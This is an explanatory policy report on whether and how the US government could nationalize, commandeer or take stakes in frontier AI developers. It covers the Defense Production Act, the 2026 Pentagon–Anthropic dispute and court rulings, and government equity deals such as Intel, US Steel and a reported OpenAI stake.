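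| Sharing wealth and power | Ackerman, Senator Sanders | Shares, profits and seats on the board | Technical decisions, at least at first |

The first two motives can lead to opposite policies. A government racing China would speed up data center permits and send chips to the leading developers, while one afraid of superintelligence might take over the same developers to stop them. S. 2938 allows for such a takeover by listing nationalization as a way of "preventing or managing" the technology. Talk of nationalization alone therefore doesn't show whether officials want to speed up development or end it.

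Ackerman's position is hard to place in a single row because he also cites the danger of extinction. But his plan would take everything from the owners, including control, so it would mean full nationalization. Sanders's tax would leave the companies operating, with the public as a large shareholder.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) of the University of Cambridge proposes a public-private partnership, led by the United States with its allies, that would carry out frontier training at a few heavily guarded sites. Belfield thinks this would be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by technology companies or by one country. Governments would start with a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well, absorb the remaining private projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced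 chips would give countries and companies a reason to join. The process might take years or decades.

The case for the partnership rests partly on cost. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run might need a data center drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought almost no company could afford this. But the largest technology companies have since shown they can raise that much, so the case now depends on the arguments about safety and legitimacy, which are harder to test before anyone has tried such a partnership.

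### The case against state control

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that competition is how an industry finds out which ideas work. If the state co-owned AI systems, officials would have to choose which companies to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to allow. Companies would then focus on pleasing officials, and the favored ones would use their position to keep rivals out. R Street cites OECD reports that found state-owned enterprises prone to political interference and patronage. It also notes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies a few years ago, so a planner choosing winners then would probably have missed them.

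R Street thinks state control would also weaken the United States against China, because private investment and openness to new companies put America ahead. This directly challenges the Commission, which wanted a national program to help the country compete with China.

R Street's last argument is that officials with leverage over a company could pressure it about what its models tell people. As a precedent, it cites Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr's threats to broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. To address the problems that lead people to propose nationalization, it prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

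The argument about speech is the most convincing of these, because it applies to almost any form of state control and does not assume that officials are incompetent. The argument about competition is strong against a single state developer but weaker against the Commission's plan, which would have paid several companies. R Street writes of thousands of entrepreneurs, whereas Belfield counts only five to ten companies that can train frontier models. Merging those companies would still reduce competition, but much less than R Street's description implies.

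Bostrom offers an alternative called "open global investment". One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom prefers this for three reasons. Property law is old and well tested, unlike any new institution designed for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in protecting the arrangement. And it could start at once, because the present situation already resembles it.

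Supporters of nationalization often call it fairer than private ownership, and Bostrom answers with a calculation. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything:

G = 1 − 2B

If Americans owned a national AGI project in equal shares and nobody else owned any of it, its ownership would be less equal than world stock ownership, as measured by the Gini coefficient (G), where a higher number means more inequality. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so a curve showing the total share owned by the poorest people, as more of the population is counted, would stay at zero for the first 95.8% and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under that curve, B, is ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, and G = 1 − 2B, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that G for world stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

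The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes the investment model look better than it is. It assumes that AGI shares would be held as widely as other stocks, but founders, employees and early investors own much of the private developers. Founders might also have more voting power than their ownership suggests, because some shares in Bostrom's own example carry 1,000 votes each. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under this model, but argues that they would have even less in a national project.

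The promise not to nationalize is the weakest part of the model. Bostrom admits that an AGI company might be easier to expropriate than a defense contractor, since it could make enormous profits while employing few people and taking the jobs of many others. To make a seizure harder, he suggests keeping model weights and data centers in several countries. He also considers giving a group of foreign governments keys that, used together, could shut down the data centers. A government worried about spies would be unlikely to allow this. If a developer started moving its weights abroad, that would suggest it feared a takeover.

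Under Bostrom's model, the state could still block products, halt development until a company met safety standards, and place its own people inside the company. He says the model could even accommodate a public-private partnership or other forms of soft nationalization, which R Street rejects. He and R Street agree mainly in opposing state ownership.

Bostrom also objects to proposals like Belfield's, arguing that an international project would need huge public funding, take a long time to set up, and struggle to keep secrets with staff from many countries, even if they were all allies. But Belfield's partnership would include the companies and begin with a pilot, so the objection about speed applies mostly to the later stages.

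### What followed the calls

Congress has not publicly created or funded an AGI program since the Commission asked for one. S. 2938 has not become law, so the Energy Department is not required to draw up the options for nationalization that the bill calls for. The allied partnership has not reached the pilot stage.

The lack of funding is good evidence against an open program but weaker evidence against a secret one. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, even though Congress was paying for it.

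Meanwhile, the government became more involved in AI in ways that none of these calls had described. It launched the Genesis Mission, a science program at the Department of Energy, and President Trump became interested in shareholdings in AI companies. The calls have been a poor guide to what officials would do, though they showed that the idea had supporters in both parties.

An official recommendation can be a strong sign when it comes from the industry's regulator and the president already has the legal authority to act. Both were true in 1917, when Wilson took over the railroads within a month of the Interstate Commerce Commission's advice to Congress. The USCC has no regulatory power, and in 2024 it was warning about a race that American companies were winning. A comparable sign for AI would be a takeover recommendation from an agency that already supervises the developers, such as the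 Commerce or Energy Department, especially if it came with a budget request.

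## What can the Defense Production Act force an AI developer to do?

People who say the US government could commandeer an AI company usually have the Defense Production Act (DPA) in mind. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could turn private industry to military production. The parts still in force let the president order companies to accept and fill government contracts, but not take their property. Nobody knows how far courts would let the president use that power over AI companies.

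### The powers still in force

The original act had seven titles. Congress renewed three of them in 1953 and let the other four expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, describes what remains:

- Title I, on priorities and allocations, lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work.
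- Title III, on finance, provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. A company can turn the money down.
- Title VII lets the president demand information from companies. It also contains the act's definitions.

The act's definition of national defense includes energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a president could easily fit AI into it.

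Only Title I can force a developer to do business with the government. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates Title I's routine use from powers that courts have hardly tested. In routine use, an agency marks a contract as a rated order, and the supplier has to fill it before any unrated order. Rated orders are either DX or DO, and DX orders go first. The Pentagon keeps DX for a short list of its most urgent programs. Agencies regularly use ratings for ordinary defense purchases, including software.

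The government can also force a company to accept a contract it does not want, and it can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary or appropriate. During the Korean War it used allocation to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, found that presidents have barely used allocation since. Willfully refusing a Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A frontier developer could easily afford the fine, but its executives might worry about prison.

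The expired Title II let the president requisition property for national defense. If Congress restored it, that would be one of the strongest signs that the government was moving to take over AI development. Lawmakers have renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, through several wars and a pandemic, without restoring this power. Title I already puts government orders first, so ordinary procurement hardly needs Title II, and few members would vote to bring it back unless they expected a president to use it. A president who seized an AI developer's data centers could then rely on a statute, placing the seizure in the safest of Justice Jackson's categories. But Congress might revive the power for medicines or minerals, and a version limited to physical goods might not cover model weights.

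### A reporting rule and a threat

President Biden applied the act to frontier developers in October 2023. His executive order required them to report to the government on their training runs, the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave, and how they held and protected their model weights. The order relied on Title VII, so it could require developers to provide information but could not stop them from training or releasing a model. Some Republicans still called it overreach, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

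Thirteen months later his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, threatened to go much further and use the Defense Production Act to obtain Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic had signed a contract with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025 that barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept. Hegseth said he would use the Act if Anthropic refused.

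Hegseth did not publicly name a title. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, inferred that he meant Title I, the only one that could compel a sale. A developer covered by Biden's order still made all its own decisions. Under a Title I order, the government would choose the customer and perhaps decide what the customer could do with the model.

### What the threat could have achieved

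The strength of the government's case depends largely on whether the company already sells what the government demands. The act is unclear on whether the president can make a company supply something it does not offer. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have assumed that he can. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have stated such a power plainly. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support him, because they let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply.

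The mildest demand would be priority access to Claude, meaning that Anthropic would serve military requests before those of other customers. The government would be getting an existing product on existing terms, and its authority to require this is well established. Anthropic had never objected to it.

Hegseth probably wanted Claude without the contractual limits, which is a harder case. The government could argue that this is the same product because only the terms of sale change, not the weights or abilities. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody. The regulations help Anthropic, because they let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the allocation power helps the government, because it lets the president set conditions. Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed how the act applies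 to AI, thought that neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause tilts the case toward the government.

Anthropic's position may be weaker than its two regulatory defenses suggest. The defenses, one for items a company does not supply and one for terms of sale, apply only if the Commerce Department does not direct otherwise. The administration that issued the order could therefore remove them, leaving Anthropic with its arguments about the statute and the Constitution.

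The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the restraints that training had put into the model itself. That looks much more like a new product, so the government's case is weakest here. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But under the major questions doctrine, courts have become skeptical when an administration finds vast powers in vague wording. The Supreme Court had just used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

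Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act, so the Pentagon would start from a better position. Anthropic could also object on free-speech grounds, arguing that its training decisions express its values and that the state cannot make it express others. The Supreme Court has not settled whether that argument works for AI models. The retraining would also depend on researchers who might well object to it, and a judge could not easily tell whether they were doing their best.

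Hegseth needed only a credible threat, even if he might lose in court. Rozenshtein expected that Anthropic would have to obey a formal order while it asked a court to suspend it. Other developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. When a company gives in to a private threat, there is no order for the public to find, which is a serious problem for anyone watching for signs of state control.

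### What the Pentagon did instead

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon dropped the DPA threat. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that within a week the government went from calling Claude too important to do without to calling it too dangerous to use.

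Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This was a bigger threat than losing a customer, because Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power, are large Pentagon contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein found no legal basis for such a broad ban. They described the government's approach as close to "the beginning of a partial nationalization" of the AI industry, because the government tried to get the technology on its own terms and then tried to ruin the company that refused.

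That description overstates what happened. The Pentagon gained no say over what Anthropic trained or released, and it gave up a model it was using. Anthropic kept its limits. But other developers could see what might happen to them if they refused, and that matters more for the long-term balance of power than the contract did.

Two procurement laws let the government exclude a supplier in this way: section 3252, which covers only the Pentagon, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic's lawsuits over them went to different courts.

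| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it can affect | The Pentagon's | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Notice to the company | None | Normally 30 days, with a chance to respond |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

Before 2026, the only publicly reported use of either law was against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic learned of it by email the next day, and on March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

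Anthropic sued, and on March 26 the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). In August she issued a final ruling that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

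Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under FASCSA by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national-security tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This reasoning could apply to any developer that has views on how the military uses its models, because every developer can change a model it trains. A government that took the fear seriously would want its own copy of the weights or control over training.

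On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

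The Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its switch away from Anthropic by June. Judge Lin's ruling did not require it to keep using Claude, as MeriTalk noted. In September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

### How a chip order could end private training

The government might have more success ordering computing power from AI developers' suppliers than giving orders to the developers themselves. Suppose Northgate, an invented cloud provider, has 500,000 AI chips. Lakeside AI rents 350,000 of them, 200,000 to train its next model and 150,000 to serve its customers. Other companies rent the remaining 150,000. Lakeside expects the training run to take 100 days.

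The Pentagon now places a rated order for 250,000 chips. Northgate has to fill it first, which leaves 250,000 chips for contracts that add up to 500,000, and it decides to give each customer half. Lakeside gets 175,000. If it goes on serving its customers, it has only 25,000 chips left for training. The run needs 200,000 × 100 = 20 million chip-days, so it will now take:

20,000,000 ÷ 25,000 = 800 days

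Lakeside's rivals would have released several better models by then. It could stop serving its customers and put all 175,000 chips into training, which would bring the run down to about 114 days, but it would have no revenue. (All of this assumes that training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips.)

If the government placed similar orders with every large cloud provider, private frontier training could stop without any company changing hands. Lakeside's shareholders would still own Lakeside, and Northgate would still own its data centers but rent them to the government. The government would then have enough computing power to train frontier models itself, or to decide which developer could.

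Northgate already rents out chips, so in Rozenshtein's terms the Pentagon would be asking for an existing product. That gives the order a stronger legal basis than a demand for an unrestricted Claude would have. A developer that owns its chips and rents none of them out could argue that it does not sell computing power. Google could not make that argument because it runs a large cloud business.

The most specific objection is that the act requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and the government must be otherwise unable to meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service treats these findings as a condition for using Title I at all. But the statute requires them only for market-wide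 control, so the government could argue that a single rated order needs no findings. That argument would be harder to make for orders that took half the country's AI chips, though the government might still claim that renting out computing power is a service and not a "material".

Lakeside could also invoke the major questions doctrine, since Congress wrote the act with metals and weapons in mind. If officials had recently quarreled with Lakeside, it could argue that the military need was a pretext. Courts can reject an action when the official reason for it is contrived, and Judge Lin's ruling suggests that some courts would examine that reason closely.

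A claim for compensation from the government would probably fail. In 1917 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for the following year, and a buyer named Omnia lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. Lakeside also could not easily sue Northgate, because the DPA protects companies from liability for complying with orders issued under it. A president who diverted chips this way could cite a statute, which Truman could not do when he defended the steel seizure. The developers would bear most of the cost.

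### In force until December 11, 2026

The power to issue these orders is temporary, and Congress keeps extending it. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and returned in November, when a new law extended it to January 30, 2026. The annual defense act then extended it to September 30, 2026. A single sentence in a stopgap spending law that took effect in early September moved that date to December 11, 2026.

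The act was therefore still in force at the beginning of December 2026, but was due to expire within days. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had still not agreed on another stopgap funding bill on November 30, though a senator on the appropriations committee expected one lasting until February or March. That bill would extend the act only if it included a clause to do so.

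A lapse in the act would be poor evidence that the government was giving up control of industry. The act expired from October 1990 to August 1991, and the United States fought the Gulf War during that period. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists four sections that never expire. One of them lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants some protection from antitrust law. Frontier developers could use such an agreement to pool chips or research, much as the railroads pooled resources under their own War Board in 1917.

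A longer renewal is waiting in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 30, 2031. The financial services committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion in mid-August. Its main changes are these:

- The president could use Title I only where "necessary", and no longer where merely "appropriate".
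- To control the civilian market in a material, he would also need a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.
- That control could last no more than one year, with a possible extension of 180 days.
- The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- Purchases of shares with DPA money could not bring the government's holding to 15% or more of a company.
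- A new subcommittee would study how emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors, affect national defense.

The emergency condition would be fairly easy to meet, since presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are usually in effect. The time limit would do more to restrain a government-run project, which would probably need the chips for several years. It is unclear whether either would apply to a single rated order. The bill's changes to Title I also do not settle whether a company must supply a product it does not sell, which is the central question in the Anthropic dispute. The bill would not restore the power to requisition property.

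### Ordinary uses and rare ones

Presidents invoke the DPA so often that an invocation alone is almost no evidence of a takeover. In April 2026 Trump used it for energy projects, including natural gas processing and storage. In June he used it again for munitions, after the war with Iran had drained US weapon stocks (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026). Biden had used it for clean energy. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties have turned it into a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries.

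Most of these uses involve Title III money, and the amounts are growing. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since the 2020 fiscal year, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. The largest purposes that the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, minerals and munitions. Even a large grant for AI data centers would fit this pattern and leave developers in charge of their models.

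A Title I order to a frontier developer could be much more informative, depending on its terms. An order for priority access to a model the company already sells to the government would be routine procurement. An order to supply a model on terms the company had publicly refused would show that the developer could no longer refuse the government on at least one important decision. Hegseth's threat is the closest the government is publicly known to have come to such an order.

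In 2024, the USCC recommended a DX rating for AI. An ordinary DO rating already puts government orders ahead of civilian ones, but a DX rating would also put AI ahead of most other weapons programs. Military officials would not accept that lightly, so the rating would show how much the Pentagon was willing to give up for AI. It would not show who was going to run the AI program. If the rating went to suppliers of chips and electrical equipment for private data centers, it could strengthen the developers.

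Allocating chips would be the clearest sign, because the government would be choosing which AI projects could go ahead. It would also be hard to hide, because every company that lost its chips would have a reason to complain, and probably to sue.

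## Does a government shareholding lead to government control?

Buying shares in a company is less coercive than issuing it a compulsory order, and the Trump administration has done it often. The deal tracker of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, lists 30 deals announced by July 2026, worth $26.7 billion, that gave the government shares or something close to shares. Lincicome (2026) wrote in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the Cato Institute had counted 31 by August. The sectors he lists include steel, critical minerals, semiconductors, nuclear power, rocket motors and quantum computing, but not frontier AI.

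How much control a government gains depends much more on the rights attached to its shares than on the size of its stake, and those rights vary widely between deals.

### What a shareholder can decide

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Shareholders vote to elect directors and to approve a few major decisions, such as a merger. The directors choose the chief executive, who runs the company. Shareholders do not normally vote on training runs or release dates, so even a large shareholder has to influence those decisions through the board.

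In the earlier example, the Treasury bought 20% of Lakeside AI and agreed to vote with the management. Suppose it had instead been free to vote as it chose. If the owners of 80% of the shares vote at the annual meeting, the Treasury casts 20 ÷ 80 = 25% of the votes. It could then replace the board with the support of investors holding another 20% or so of the shares. It could realistically win that support if thousands of funds own the rest, but it could not replace the board this way if the founders control most of the votes.

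A government can also negotiate for more or less than ordinary voting shares:

- Passive shares bring the profits of ownership, but the holder gives up its votes or promises to follow the board.
- A board seat lets the holder's director see the company's plans and argue about them. It is still only one vote among perhaps ten, and a director's legal duty is to the company.
- A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, sometimes only if a specified event occurs.
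- A golden share lets its holder veto specified company decisions, however small the holding.

Warrants can be very valuable. The Pentagon's warrants in the mining company Trilogy Metals give it ten years to buy another 3.75% of the company for one cent a share, according to CFR's *How the Government Invests*. Some deals also give the government rights over a single decision. For example, it can force Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors, to sell shares to the public if the company's value passes $30 billion.

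### Three deals from 2025

| | Intel | MP Materials | US Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Computer chips | Rare-earth mining and magnets | Steel |
| Date | August 2025 | July 2025 | June 2025 |
| Stake | 9.9% | 15%, if the Pentagon converts its preferred shares and uses its warrant | One golden share |
| Price | $8.9 billion, mostly from grants already promised | $400 million | Nothing |
| Legal source | CHIPS and Science Act | Mainly Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) | Section 721 of the DPA, on foreign takeovers |
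| Board seat | No | No | One |
| Main power | A warrant that penalizes the sale of Intel's factories | Consent to foreign directors and some transactions | Vetoes over plant closures, moving jobs abroad and other decisions |

The Intel stake is by far the largest and gives the government the least formal power. The terms, disclosed in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), require the Commerce Department to vote for the board's nominees and proposals. This puts almost a tenth of the votes on the managers' side in disputes with other investors. But the department can vote freely on anything that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, and officials could read that exception broadly.

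The warrant constrains Intel more. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business within five years, the government can buy about 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. Intel sold new shares at $95 in August 2026, according to the corporate-filings service Boardroom Alpha. At that price, the government would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $22.8 billion, gaining $18 billion at the expense of the other shareholders. Although the government is supposedly a passive investor, its warrant makes giving up majority ownership of the business very expensive. A similar warrant at an AI developer could take effect if the company released a model without approval.

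At MP Materials, the government's leverage comes mostly from the contracts that came with the shares. The Pentagon guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years. MP received an average of $51 in 2024 (Kannan, Handler and Lange, *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, 2025). If market prices stayed at that level, the Pentagon would pay $59 of every $110. It also promised to find buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory, lent the company $150 million and took a share of its profits above a threshold.

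In return, MP needs the Pentagon's consent to nominate a foreign citizen as a director or to carry out certain share and asset deals. It also had to stop selling to certain foreign customers, according to Mason, Sainz and colleagues in *Inside the MP Materials Deal*. MP warned its investors that the Pentagon would need more money in future to meet its obligations. MP therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the Pentagon, its largest shareholder, whatever voting rights the Pentagon has.

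The US Steel deal is the closest to state control, although the government has no claim on the profits. President Trump made the golden share a condition of approving the company's purchase by Japan's Nippon Steel. According to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), the government can block decisions including a new headquarters, purchases of competing American businesses, some closures of existing plants, and cuts to Nippon's promised $11 billion investment. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the company's charter gives the power of consent to Donald J. Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time.

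The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* defends the arrangement on the grounds that courts cannot review a president's finding that a foreign takeover threatens national security, and that the company agreed to the terms. It also argues that a golden share is more flexible than a fixed list of prohibitions, because the company can try to talk officials out of a veto. That is true, but a golden share also leaves the outcome to officials' judgment of each plan. And the company's consent was hardly free, since the alternative was to lose a $14.9 billion sale.

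Section 721 would be harder to use on a frontier developer that no foreign company is trying to buy. But it also covers some smaller foreign investments in sensitive technology, so officials might be able to use it on a developer that raised money from a foreign government's fund.

The legal basis for the other stakes is weaker. Lincicome points out that the CHIPS Act does not expressly authorize the government to own shares, and Intel warned its investors that a court or Congress might void the deal. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that only one of the four agencies involved in the 30 deals, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear authority to own shares. Congress designed that authority for development projects abroad. A defense bill pending in August 2026 would also give the Pentagon explicit permission to own shares.

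### What the government has done with its rights

The golden share was first tested within three months. In September 2025 US Steel told 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop operations there in November, though it planned to keep paying them, Fortune (2025) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told the company that Trump would use his veto, according to a White House statement quoted in the Associated Press article *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*. The company kept the plant running.

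Two months later Trump, as holder of the golden share, appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to US Steel's board and authorized another Commerce official to exercise the vetoes (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

In June 2026 a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used the golden share in its first year. "A little bit," he answered, but then indicated that it had not needed to, because the two sides largely agreed (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). He described the approach as "noses in, fingers out". His answer is hard to reconcile with what the White House said about Granite City, unless he was counting only formal vetoes. The company changed course after a warning, so there may have been nothing left to veto. Counting only formal uses of a golden share would miss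 most of its effect.

The MP Materials consent rights can also have an effect without being used, because a company that expects the Pentagon to reject a foreign director will not nominate one.

In Intel's case, officials have reportedly pressed other companies more than Intel. When Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, Trump and Lutnick reportedly urged him to have chips made in Intel's factories. Apple got the exemption. Ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel, reportedly surprising Intel's executives. The deal was still unconfirmed in August 2026. Lincicome, who opposes government shareholding, says Nvidia and SpaceX also announced arrangements with Intel under similar reported pressure.

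### Proposals for AI developers

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier developers and in companies using AI, and could pay the returns to American households. In early June Senator Sanders proposed his 50% tax, payable in shares, and the news outlet NOTUS reported that officials were considering stakes in the leading AI companies.

Trump confirmed the discussions on June 5. He spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the American public and said that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He gave no percentages or terms. CNBC reported the same day that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate the shares. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing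 Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the stake at 1% to 5%.

On July 2 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake and had proposed that other American developers do the same. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree. In *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report and noted that an offer could improve OpenAI's relations with the administration, which had just asked the company to delay a model.

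By mid-August, none of these proposals had produced a completed deal, and the government had bought shares in other companies but not in any frontier developer. As of December 2026, the public evidence supports describing the OpenAI stake only as a reported offer. Sanders's plan is a legislative proposal.

### What 5% would buy

OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued the company at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, about the same as the government's Intel stake in July. That is about $320 for each of roughly 134 million American households. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value a year would send each household about $13 a year. The 50% stake in Sanders's plan would be worth ten times as much, and his plan specifies voting rights and board seats, which the reported OpenAI offer does not.

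A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government very little control. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors, so the stake would not let the government choose any of them. The government's percentage would also shrink whenever OpenAI sold new shares, unless the deal protected it.

An ordinary public shareholder in Anthropic would have even less say. The Fortune article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* describes the company's plan for going public in October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote.

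All the other shares together therefore have 49.9%. If each has an equal vote, an investor with 5% of them has:

0.05 × 49.9% ≈ 2.5% of the vote

The founders could outvote even an investor who bought all of those shares. This arrangement can change, because the founders lose their majority after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company, and the company can amend the trust's powers.

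To control Anthropic, a government would need the founders' share, the right to choose the trustees, or a new golden share of its own. Acquiring any of these would be much stronger evidence of a takeover than buying ordinary stock, even a large amount. But the structure protects Anthropic only from its shareholders, not from a law or a valid government order.

### Sharing wealth or gaining leverage

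Supporters of public stakes can argue that the stakes give the public a share of the gains from AI and leave technical decisions to the companies. The Intel deal shows that the government can write passive terms. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says those terms ease some critics' fears of undue influence. The Obama administration left daily management of General Motors alone even when the government owned most of the company. Unlike grants, stakes can also repay taxpayers for the risks they take. OpenAI's donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing, and an independent fund could hold them separately from the officials who regulate AI.

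Critics reply that the state cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. If the government held 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, and blocking an Anthropic model raised OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would gain about $4.3 billion. Equal stakes in every leading developer, as OpenAI reportedly suggested, would remove most of the reason to favor one, but the government would still have a reason to protect them all from start-ups and free open-weight models.

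The financial motive is probably weaker than this suggests. A gain of $4.3 billion is less than 0.1% of annual federal spending, and such gains barely count under budget rules. Roytburg found that no budget document recorded the Intel stake's growth from $8.9 billion to $42 billion. The political motive is stronger, because officials who have announced a deal want it to succeed. Trump publicly celebrated Intel's rising share price, and according to Sandler in *State Capitalism in America*, agencies have promised to use state power to make their investments more valuable.

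Some evidence suggests that the government favors companies it has invested in, but favoritism is hard to distinguish from ordinary policy. Three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris, the company won two very large missile contracts. Lincicome treats this as favoritism, but the government also needed more missiles that year and would have had reason to sign contracts with a big supplier anyway.

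It is also unclear how much extra leverage the shares provide. The US government already buys from AI developers and controls exports of their technology. Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign two weeks before the Intel deal, when the government owned no shares in the company. A stake in a frontier developer might likewise reflect power the government already had over the company, without adding much to it.

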